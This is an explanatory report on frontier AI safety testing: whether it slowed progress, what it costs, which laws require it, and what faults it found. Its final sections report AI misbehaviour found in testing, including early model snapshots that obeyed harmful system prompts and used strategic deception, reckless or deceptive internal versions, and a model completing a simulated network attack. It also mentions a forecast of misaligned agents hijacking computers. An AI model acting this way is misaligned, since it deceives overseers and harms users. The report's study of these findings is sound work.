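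Amodei's reasons for slowing down have been fairly consistent since the September essay. One is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. Another is that the Hugging Face incident suggested what a more capable model might do if it behaved the same way. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei expected that within six to 12 months, AI agents with the wrong goals might be able to build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the November essay, Amodei adds that if one company adopts a responsible practice and job candidates mention it when they turn down its rivals, the rivals often become more interested in the practice.

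### The charge of self-interest

Critics question the timing of Amodei's essay, which came eleven days after Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering on 19 November. The blog Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already listed the pretraining delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. The essay presented the same delay as an example of leadership on safety. The blog also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule.

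Because a false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something. It is less certain whether the delay cost the company much. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy them that day for an unrelated reason, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

David Sacks made a related charge in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture" for wanting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford. Albergotti disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), judging that Amodei and Jack Clark sincerely believed in the dangers. The rules that Amodei proposed in November do fit Sacks's theory, since a company with $81 billion in new capital could more easily bear mandatory tests and a wait of 60 to 90 days.

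A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. A threshold that high would rarely burden Anthropic or a small competitor. The draft therefore supports the suspicion that Anthropic prefers rules that would rarely constrain it, more than the suspicion that it wants rules that burden small competitors.

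In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the middle position that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice for reasons outsiders can't see. A company's motive matters little for measuring a past delay, but it matters for predicting the next one. A company that delays a release when waiting does it little harm, or impresses investors, might not delay when a test fails at a time when waiting would hurt the business.

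### The promise Anthropic dropped

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of Claude but chose to continue safety testing instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's 2024 article *Inside Anthropic* estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The race that Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. He told the magazine that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

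Anthropic later made a formal commitment, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards. It hoped competitors would make similar commitments. In February 2026 it dropped this commitment, reasoning that if one careful developer stopped while competitors carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

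This reasoning matches the race models, in which no developer wants to give up its position alone. OpenAI had similarly written into its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In both cases, competition led a company to weaken its conditions for release before any test had triggered them.

Yet Anthropic's delays in 2026 came after it had dropped the promise. In April it withheld Mythos Preview although its policy no longer required this, and in November it postponed pretraining without waiting for its rivals to do the same. A formal commitment is therefore a poor guide to whether a company will delay, and the size of its lead may be a better one. Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of most other developers in 2026, and the delays whose length is known lasted weeks or a few months, too short for either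 company to fall far behind. According to Johnson's report on the November essay, Amodei suggested that Anthropic won't stand still while competitors pass it. If a test revealed a fault that needed a year of repairs, a company would be under far more pressure not to delay than after any result disclosed in 2026.

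## Whether frontier progress slowed after testing began

On most measures, the abilities of the best models grew faster after the Bletchley summit than before it. This suggests that testing did not greatly slow development, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because computing power, investment and AI's own help with research all grew over the same years and could have offset any slowdown from testing.

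### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually finishes much sooner.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

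chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at two hours and β at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and its data showed the frontier horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set of tasks and estimated the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR (2026) did not re-estimate the models from before 2023. The new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth.

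Individual models show the same trend. According to Understanding AI, GPT-4 managed four-minute tasks in March 2023 and OpenAI's o1 managed 40-minute tasks in December 2024, so the horizon doubled about every six months. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours. From o1 to Opus 4.5, the horizon therefore doubled about every four months, or every three to six months given the uncertainty about Opus alone.

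Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If the human times were all off by the same factor, every model's horizon would be wrong but the growth rate would not change. An error confined to the long tasks would distort the growth rate, since only recent models can do them. METR timed people on 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too high, the recent speed-up is exaggerated.

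METR also considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The last model it added was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May 2026, so the series ends before the US government restricted any release or OpenAI paused any training.

### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average would not work, because old models took easy benchmarks and new models take hard ones. Epoch instead estimates an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a slope a for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

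1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's ability. Because some models have been tested on both old and new benchmarks, all models can be placed on one scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The scale has no natural unit, so a ten-point gain at the top may not be the same practical improvement as a ten-point gain lower down. Scores also depend on the mix of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models do better on software and worse on mathematics than their overall scores would predict.

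A simple fit to the index, allowing one change of slope, shows progress roughly doubling in speed in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully in April. It fitted eight curves to the earlier part of each data series and checked how well they predicted later models' results. For the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best fit used one straight line for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, and another for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise rate.

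A fourth index showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine-learning problems, allowing five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it, too little to detect a change reliably. The three series that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

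The break came within about a year of the Bletchley summit, but the arrival of reasoning models and the heavier use of reinforcement learning probably caused it. This change in training methods was enough to hide any modest effect of safety testing, which began at about the same time.

### Intervals between major releases

Release dates are a cruder measure, and the answer depends on which releases one counts. The table includes a release only when a company first lets customers use a model with a new whole number in its name, so it includes GPT-5 but not GPT-5.1.

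| Company | Generations | Months between them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 (June 2020), GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-6 (around September 2026) | 33, 29, about 13 |
| Anthropic | Claude 1 (March 2023), Claude 2 (July 2023), Claude 3 (March 2024), Claude 4 (May 2025), Claude 5 (June 2026) | 4, 8, 15, 13 |
| Google | Gemini 1 (December 2023), Gemini 2 (December 2024), Gemini 3 (November 2025), Gemini 4 (October 2026) | 12, 11, about 10 |

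The last date is approximate: Zvi, in *AI #188*, described Gemini 4 Argon as still rolling out at the start of October.

OpenAI's intervals shortened sharply after the summit and Google's shortened slightly. Anthropic's lengthened, but it was a new company in 2023, and its first two models came unusually close together. The intervals also depend on how companies name their models. OpenAI released six numbered versions between GPT-5 and GPT-6, about one every two months, and could have called any of them GPT-6. And if testing delayed every release by the same amount, the intervals would not change.

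### METR's study of Anthropic

These measures mostly miss models that companies have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, includes them, so it is the best available evidence on the pace of research rather than of releases.

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's summary, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, staff numbers and internal surveys. Their main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes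 METR as saying that the company made as much progress in a year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025.

Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

Including unreleased models strengthened the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which did not include the newest models, was 1.7. Zvi points out that one could still argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

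METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though this figure was very uncertain. On those figures, AI's help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. *My picture of the present in AI* had earlier estimated a much smaller speedup of 1.15 to 1.2 times, reasoning that engineering is only part of research labour and that research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect in informal polls, saying they were about 12 times as productive with the newest internal model, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

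The study's biggest weakness is that outsiders can't check it. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the removals make METR's work harder to check but said that the details could help others go faster. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

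METR also listed reasons why its figure could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a doubling less impressive. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index has sometimes understated gains in practical usefulness.

Anthropic's pace roughly doubled during this period, even though it ran many tests of its own and shared models with governments. That is hard to reconcile with any claim that testing nearly halts frontier research. But METR was studying AI's contribution to research and did not estimate how fast Anthropic would have moved with fewer tests. METR's data also end before Anthropic began its 14-day wait and postponed pretraining.

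### Why faster progress doesn't prove that testing is free

Several inputs to research, including computing power and money, were growing quickly. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the amount of AI agent work the world's AI chips could run grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The chips' peak speed in simple arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

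AI also did more of the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. At Anthropic, each engineer was producing eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

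A made-up example shows how testing could slow progress without the slowdown appearing in such data. Suppose the best models gained 10 points a year on some index before testing began, and three years later more computing power and AI assistance would have raised this to 20 points a year. If testing and the repairs that follow it cut that rate by a tenth, the models gain 18 points a year. The data would show growth up 80% since testing began, even though progress that would have taken 12 months without testing now takes more than 13.

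Growth would also have been 18 points if the other inputs had raised it only to 18 and testing had not slowed it, or if they had raised it to 24 and testing had cut that by a quarter. The index would be 18 in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how fast development would have gone without testing, and nobody has observed that.

The period before the summit doesn't provide a comparison without testing either. OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for six months, so comparing the years before and after Bletchley only compares different amounts of testing. The pace of development can also affect how much testing companies do. As competition quickened, companies gave outside testers less time, so fast progress and light testing would tend to appear together even if testing had no effect on speed.

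### Developers with and without government testing

Comparing developers could in principle solve this problem. Both those that let governments test their models early and those that didn't benefited from better chips and methods, so if the first group had sped up less, testing would be a plausible reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were sharing models early by 2024. Microsoft and xAI agreed to do so only in May 2026, and Chinese developers have no such arrangement with Britain or the United States.

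Results differ widely even within the first group. In mid-2025, METR's 50% horizons were about 90 minutes for OpenAI's o3, 80 for Claude Opus 4 and 39 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to tdko. At a doubling every 4.3 months, Google was about five months behind OpenAI on these tasks, though governments had tested both companies' models. METR's estimate for xAI's Grok 4 that July was about 110 minutes, which briefly put a company outside the early-testing agreements in the lead. But the confidence interval for that estimate ran from under an hour to nearly four hours, and xAI had also been building data centres exceptionally fast.

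Selection makes the comparison less reliable, because governments want to test the most capable models first. The tested group therefore includes the leading developers, which also have the most revenue, chips and researchers. Zvi reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level on the ECI in November 2026. It would be a mistake to infer from the strength of these two models that government testing sped up their developers, or from a rival's good year that it slowed them down.

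Chinese developers are a poor control group for other reasons too. American export controls limit their access to chips, which slows them regardless of testing. They also learn from American models, so a delay to American releases could slow both groups and leave the gap between them unchanged, making it look as if testing had no effect. Chinese developers also face official checks at home. Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment, largely concerned with political content, before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public.

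The American companies that joined in 2026 look more like the leaders, but there are only about six months of data on them since then. The June executive order and the restrictions on Anthropic came within a month of their agreements and changed conditions for the whole industry. All of these companies also test their own models, so at best the comparison could show the effect of adding government testing to a company's own.

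### How large a slowdown would be visible

METR's figures for Anthropic give a rough idea of how large a slowdown the data could detect. METR measured progress at 1.9 times the old rate, with a confidence interval that reaches 2.8. Even if Anthropic's rate without testing were known exactly, the data could show that testing slowed progress only if that rate were more than 2.8 times the old one, which would mean that testing had cut progress by about a third. On the earlier illustrative figures, a 14-day wait before internal use cuts the pace by 2 to 10% and a 60-day wait by 9 to 33%, so neither effect would be detectable.

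Delays to single models are just as hard to detect. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a model released 30 days late has a horizon about 15% shorter than an on-schedule model released on the same date, and a 90-day delay makes it 38% shorter. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 reaches 45% below its central estimate, so even a 90-day delay would fall within it. Averaging over many models narrows the uncertainty, but less than it would if METR used different tasks for each one.

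A very large slowdown is easier to doubt. If testing had halved Anthropic's pace, the company would otherwise have been moving at almost four times its old rate. Training compute was not growing faster than before, so nearly all of that increase would have had to come from AI assistance, but METR found the interviews and surveys consistent with only a doubling. A slowdown of a few percent, however, could go unnoticed. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all of its research, they would have reduced a year's progress by about 7%, far too little to stand out in any of these series.

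## What testing costs in money, computing power and staff

Trend data would not reveal a slowdown of a few percent, but published prices can be used to estimate the resources that testing uses directly. Testing one frontier model costs roughly $0.5 million to $2.6 million, which is small compared with the cost of training. The wider safety work that companies announced in 2026 costs far more than testing.

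### The bill for one model

Developers don't publish itemised bills for their safety tests, so a total has to combine figures from several sources.

Computing power is usually the cheapest item. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the public Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models once through nine benchmarks, or about $4,400 per model. A single run is weak evidence, because an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. On one customer-service benchmark, the score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed on all eight runs. Running all nine benchmarks eight times would cost about $36,000 per model. Two harder tests, in which models enter machine-learning competitions or replicate research papers, together cost about $15,000 per run, or $120,000 for eight runs.

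The cost of running a test varies greatly between models. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimated that Cybench, a test of hacking skills, cost $197 to run on OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and less than $2 on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

Expert labour costs more. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, working for three months on a smaller model and more than five months on the largest. Their work costs €362,500 to €644,000, and outside evaluators add €101,000 to €410,000. The total is about $0.5 million to $1.15 million at the exchange rates of the time.

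Human comparison studies measure how well people do on the tasks used to test AI models. METR's David Rein guessed in a podcast interview (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, 2026) that the human attempts at METR's main set of tasks had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. A developer that reuses such a study for its next model pays nothing more for the human comparison.

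Rein said creating the tasks was even more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular cybersecurity benchmark would need zero-days, serious software flaws that nobody has made public, at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

There is no published figure for the cost of secure access. Before testing an unreleased model, METR has to set up access controls and debug an unfamiliar interface, which takes staff time. Developers also need secure computers for testing, but they use them for other work too.

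| Item | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | $4,000 (nine benchmarks, run once) | $156,000 (eleven benchmarks, run eight times) |
| Staff and outside evaluators | $505,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Human comparison | $0 (an existing study) | $300,000 (a new study) |
| New tests | $0 (existing tests) | $1,000,000 (ten zero-days) |
| Secure access | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total without secure access | about $0.5 million | about $2.6 million |

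The range is consistent with *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025), which puts the cost of thoroughly evaluating AI capabilities at millions of dollars a year. The range could still be too low, because developers also test snapshots during training. Running the high estimate's benchmarks on twelve snapshots instead of one would raise the computing cost from $156,000 to about $1.9 million.

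Hugging Face's article puts the cost of training a frontier model at $50 million to $100 million, so testing would add 0.5% to 5%. Newer models probably cost more to train. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites an estimate of $41 million for GPT-4's training run and a forecast of about $1 billion for models trained in 2024. Testing would add 0.05% to 0.26% to the cost of a $1 billion run, or at most 2.6% if the true cost of testing were ten times the estimate.

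### Why costs rise with capability

Better models can do longer tasks, and these cost more to test. Older benchmarks consisted mostly of short questions, and researchers found ways to shorten them by a factor of 100 to 200 without much change in how models ranked. One method cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100. For agents, which take many steps on each task, Hugging Face's article reports savings of only a factor of 2 to 3.5. There are almost no savings for tests in which the agent has to train its own model.

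Paying people to attempt the tasks gets expensive faster than running the model. Suppose METR wants three successful attempts at a task and pays professionals $100 an hour. If everyone succeeds, a two-hour task costs $600 and a 40-hour task costs $12,000. If half of the people fail, the 40-hour task costs $24,000, and twenty such tasks cost $480,000. Rein says that people fail more often on longer tasks. Redwood Research estimates that a frontier model works at about 3% of the human cost on tasks at its 50% time horizon. At that rate, six attempts by the model at the 40-hour task would cost about $720.

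Tests also become less useful over time. Once every leading model scores 95% on a benchmark, the results can't be used to rank them, and the scores may only mean that developers trained on the questions. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, called this "a crisis in benchmarking" after his company had to build its own test for its security models. A replacement test needs harder material, which is scarce. Canal would be bidding for zero-days against the Russian and North Korean governments, and each flaw loses its value as a test once someone publishes or fixes it. One frontier company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet. That would save money, but it would mean directing a capable hacking model at software that people are using.

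More money doesn't always buy a bigger test, because usage caps limit the number of runs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that limited access, information and time can make outside evaluators' results less reliable.

Testers can save computing power by stopping some runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that predicts from the early steps of an agent's run whether the agent will succeed. This works better for measuring a benchmark score than for finding rare misbehaviour, which may appear only near the end of a run. Testers could also save money by publishing detailed records of their runs, since developers, academics and auditors now often pay separately for nearly the same test.

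In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, several of whom work at the European Commission, recommend starting with cheap tests, much as UK AISI plans to. Their example is a model that might help criminals find flaws in software. In the cheapest test, researchers show the model the lines of code where they have planted a flaw. If the model fails even with this help, it is unlikely to succeed in a real attack, and testing can stop. If it succeeds, testers move on to more realistic and expensive tests. As with testing time, the savings are small for the most capable models, because they pass the cheap tests and need the expensive ones too.

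### What the government institutes can spend

CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer. Of this, $10 million is regular funding from Congress and the rest is half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times as much, or nearly $90 million. A draft bill in Congress would have authorised $100 million for CAISI, but it stalled. Another bill would raise its budget to $20 million.

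CAISI's budget gives a rough check on the estimate for one model. If CAISI spent its whole $15 million a year on evaluations, at its average of about two a month, each would cost about $625,000. The true average must be lower, because the money also pays for research and standards. But CAISI's evaluations cover only some of the risks, and developers also pay for their own tests.

The American testing body, CAISI, has a tiny budget compared with the industry it examines. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, the company takes in the equivalent of CAISI's annual budget in about two hours. If models ever have to wait for CAISI's tests, a shortage of staff and computing power would be a likely cause, and more funding could shorten the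 wait.

### What the laws require

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Government approval before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most advanced general-purpose models | Models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations | Evaluate and reduce serious risks | No |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 15 days | No |
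| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same thresholds as California | Much the same, but report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |

Only the European law directly requires developers to evaluate their models. Its duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model and to order a recall, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code is a voluntary way to comply. A developer that follows it brings in outside evaluators, with some exemptions, and compares the model's risks with criteria it set beforehand, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The developer itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and it releases the model only if they are. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but does not define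 the word, so the tests could be quick or very thorough.

The American laws mostly require disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and letting government check their claims. In both California and New York, large developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks, such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a model, they must publish a summary of those assessments. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that a system card containing the same information is enough. Leading developers already publish such documents, so this requirement should rarely delay a launch.

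New York's law could enforce release conditions that a large developer sets for itself. A large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If its framework promises to withhold a dangerous model until safeguards are ready, releasing the model early could be a violation, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

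Legislators had considered stricter rules. California's SB 1047 would have required testing before a developer could train, use or release a covered model, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. An early version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of "unreasonably" risky models, but the final law dropped the ban.

### Estimates of compliance costs

Official documents contain little information about developers' costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the European code gives no figure, only the statement that assessing and reducing serious risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) estimates costs to the state, including about $2 million a year for the Department of Justice, but does not estimate developers' costs.

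The Future Society's estimate for Europe adds €360,000 for documentation and quality management to the labour costs above. The total is about €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model, or 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment needed to build it. The organisation wanted stricter rules, and it based its estimate on a 2023 European Parliament draft rather than the final law.

Its percentages also depend on what counts as investment. For GPT-4, it divides compliance costs of about €1 million by an investment of €457 million to get 0.22%. But about nine-tenths of that investment buys chips and other hardware, which the developer can reuse for later models. Measured against the $41 million estimate for GPT-4's training run, the same compliance costs come to about 2.7%, which is still small but twelve times the published share.

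Even an inexpensive evaluation can take a long time, so The Future Society's assumptions about time matter more for the pace of development. It expects the extra internal evaluation of the largest models to last more than five months. If all of that work began after training, and other release work took 30 days, the evaluation would delay the release by more than four months. Developers can avoid most of this delay by testing during training.

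In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models to read the bill and estimate how many hours of work it would require. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an illustrative $200 an hour, the first year would cost $214,000 to $562,000. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's costs are unpredictable, but the range may owe more to the use of language models than to the law. The bill at that time also required outside audits, which the final law does not.

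Even the higher estimates are small for companies with revenue above $500 million. It would be a bigger concern if the rules had kept products off the market. Some AI products reached Europe late, but the best-known cases had other causes. Apple held back AI features there in 2024 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta postponed its assistant the same year after the Irish data protection regulator objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Both delays came before the EU's testing duties applied. The American delays of 2026 came from an export order, a White House request and the companies' own decisions, rather than from state law. A developer could still postpone a European launch because of the testing rules without saying so.

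### Testing and other safety spending

Most of the resources that companies moved to safety in 2026 were for work other than testing. Sam Altman said OpenAI had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, thezvi reports. The monitoring adds 20% overhead, which OpenAI will not charge to customers, according to The Next Web. Unlike an evaluation, this overhead continues for as long as the models run.

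OpenAI also published unusually detailed figures on its use of computing power after it restricted Astra in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that other models had previously used almost three times as much computing power as Astra-class models, and that total use fell by only about 2%.

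The chips therefore stayed in use, but work on one of OpenAI's most capable models lost more than half of its computing power. How much this slowed research depends on how useful the other work was. Researchers lost little if they ran experiments they would have needed anyway on smaller models, but they may have lost much more than 2% if they ran whatever jobs the rules still allowed.

At Anthropic, the main cost is staff. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from training and running models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The Future Society found an Anthropic job on safety testing advertised in 2023 at about €425,000 a year. A hundred people on that salary would cost more than €42 million a year,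 well over ten times the high estimate for testing one model. Some of the reassigned staff may run tests, but much of the work is on security, including finding and fixing more than 18,000 issues in the company's own systems.

Moving experienced researchers to safety testing could set back capabilities research by more than the value of their salaries, because they are hard to replace. But companies' announcements don't reliably show what they spend. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team in 2023, but Fortune (2024) reported that it never kept the promise and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power.

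### Smaller developers

The Future Society's figures partly support David Sacks's charge that strict rules favour Anthropic over smaller competitors. Compliance takes 1.34% of the investment in a €61 million model but 0.07% of the investment in a €2 billion one, because much of the work costs about the same whatever the size of the model.

According to Kahn, Dario Amodei replied that the rules Anthropic supports often exempt companies with low revenue or training costs. The laws now in force exempt most small developers. The €61 million model in The Future Society's example used 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, which discusses an earlier draft of California's law, a training run that reaches the state's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than most start-ups can afford.

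Companies just above a threshold are the most exposed to testing costs. A developer with $500 million in revenue that spent $2.6 million testing each of six models a year would spend about 3% of its revenue on testing. The same tests would cost Anthropic about 0.02% of its revenue. Unless regulators raise them, thresholds based on computing power will also cover more companies as chips get cheaper. Mougan and colleagues suggest weighing the burden of each test against the developer's size, which would help companies that have just crossed a threshold.

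Exemptions do not help small organisations that test other companies' models. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that running a single coding benchmark on some models now costs thousands of dollars, and that many academic groups cannot afford independent testing at such prices. These groups earn nothing from the models, so rising prices leave more of the testing to the developers.

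## What testing teaches developers about their models

Testing a frontier model costs $0.5 million to $2.6 million and gives the developer information about the model. Some of this information concerns faults that the developer would otherwise have to repair later, when the work is harder, so testing can save time as well as use it. Developers' documents describe many such faults but seldom record how long the repairs took.

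### Faults in training

While testing early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic's staff noticed that the model readily obeyed harmful system prompts. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a business gives a model before customers use it. Snapshots told to run a medical-advice app that sold sham products complied in almost every case. According to Anthropic's system card, published that May, staff found the cause: they had accidentally left a dataset out of the later stage of training. It was the only dataset in that stage with examples of harmful system prompts.

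Staff restored the dataset, but they also had to change the training in several other ways, and Anthropic doubts that the omission was the only cause. In the sham-medicine test, the finished model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Anthropic doesn't say how many days the repairs took. Because staff tested snapshots throughout this stage of training, some of the repair time probably overlapped with other work. A developer with no interest in safety would still want to catch this kind of mistake, since the missing dataset could just as easily have been one on accounting or medicine.

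Another fault came from the pretraining data. Some snapshots of Opus 4 mentioned a fictional company from an experiment Anthropic had published. About 150,000 of its transcripts had ended up in the data without the instructions that explained the fictional setting, so the model had learned to treat invented details as real. Staff added training examples in which the model responded to the experiment's prompts as its predecessor would have, which removed most of the problem without a new pretraining run. Anthropic can no longer rely on tests based on that experiment for Opus 4. It now puts a machine-readable tag in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can filter them out.

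Outside testers added less in this case. Apollo Research examined an early snapshot, found that it used strategic deception more than any other model Apollo had studied, and advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. But Anthropic's staff had already seen most of the same problems, and they attributed most of the behaviour to the model obeying harmful instructions.

Anthropic learned more about Claude Mythos Preview from monitored internal use than from its initial tests. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, notes that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions. Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved, though not entirely free of reckless or deceptive behaviour.

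### Abilities that ordinary use misses

Few customers ask a model to break into a company's network, so a developer can't learn from normal use whether the model can do it. UK AISI built a simulated attack of this kind with 32 steps. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10. Their scores were much closer on the institute's short expert-level challenges, where Sol scored 95% and GPT-5.5 scored 85%. The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, and the model started with access to it.

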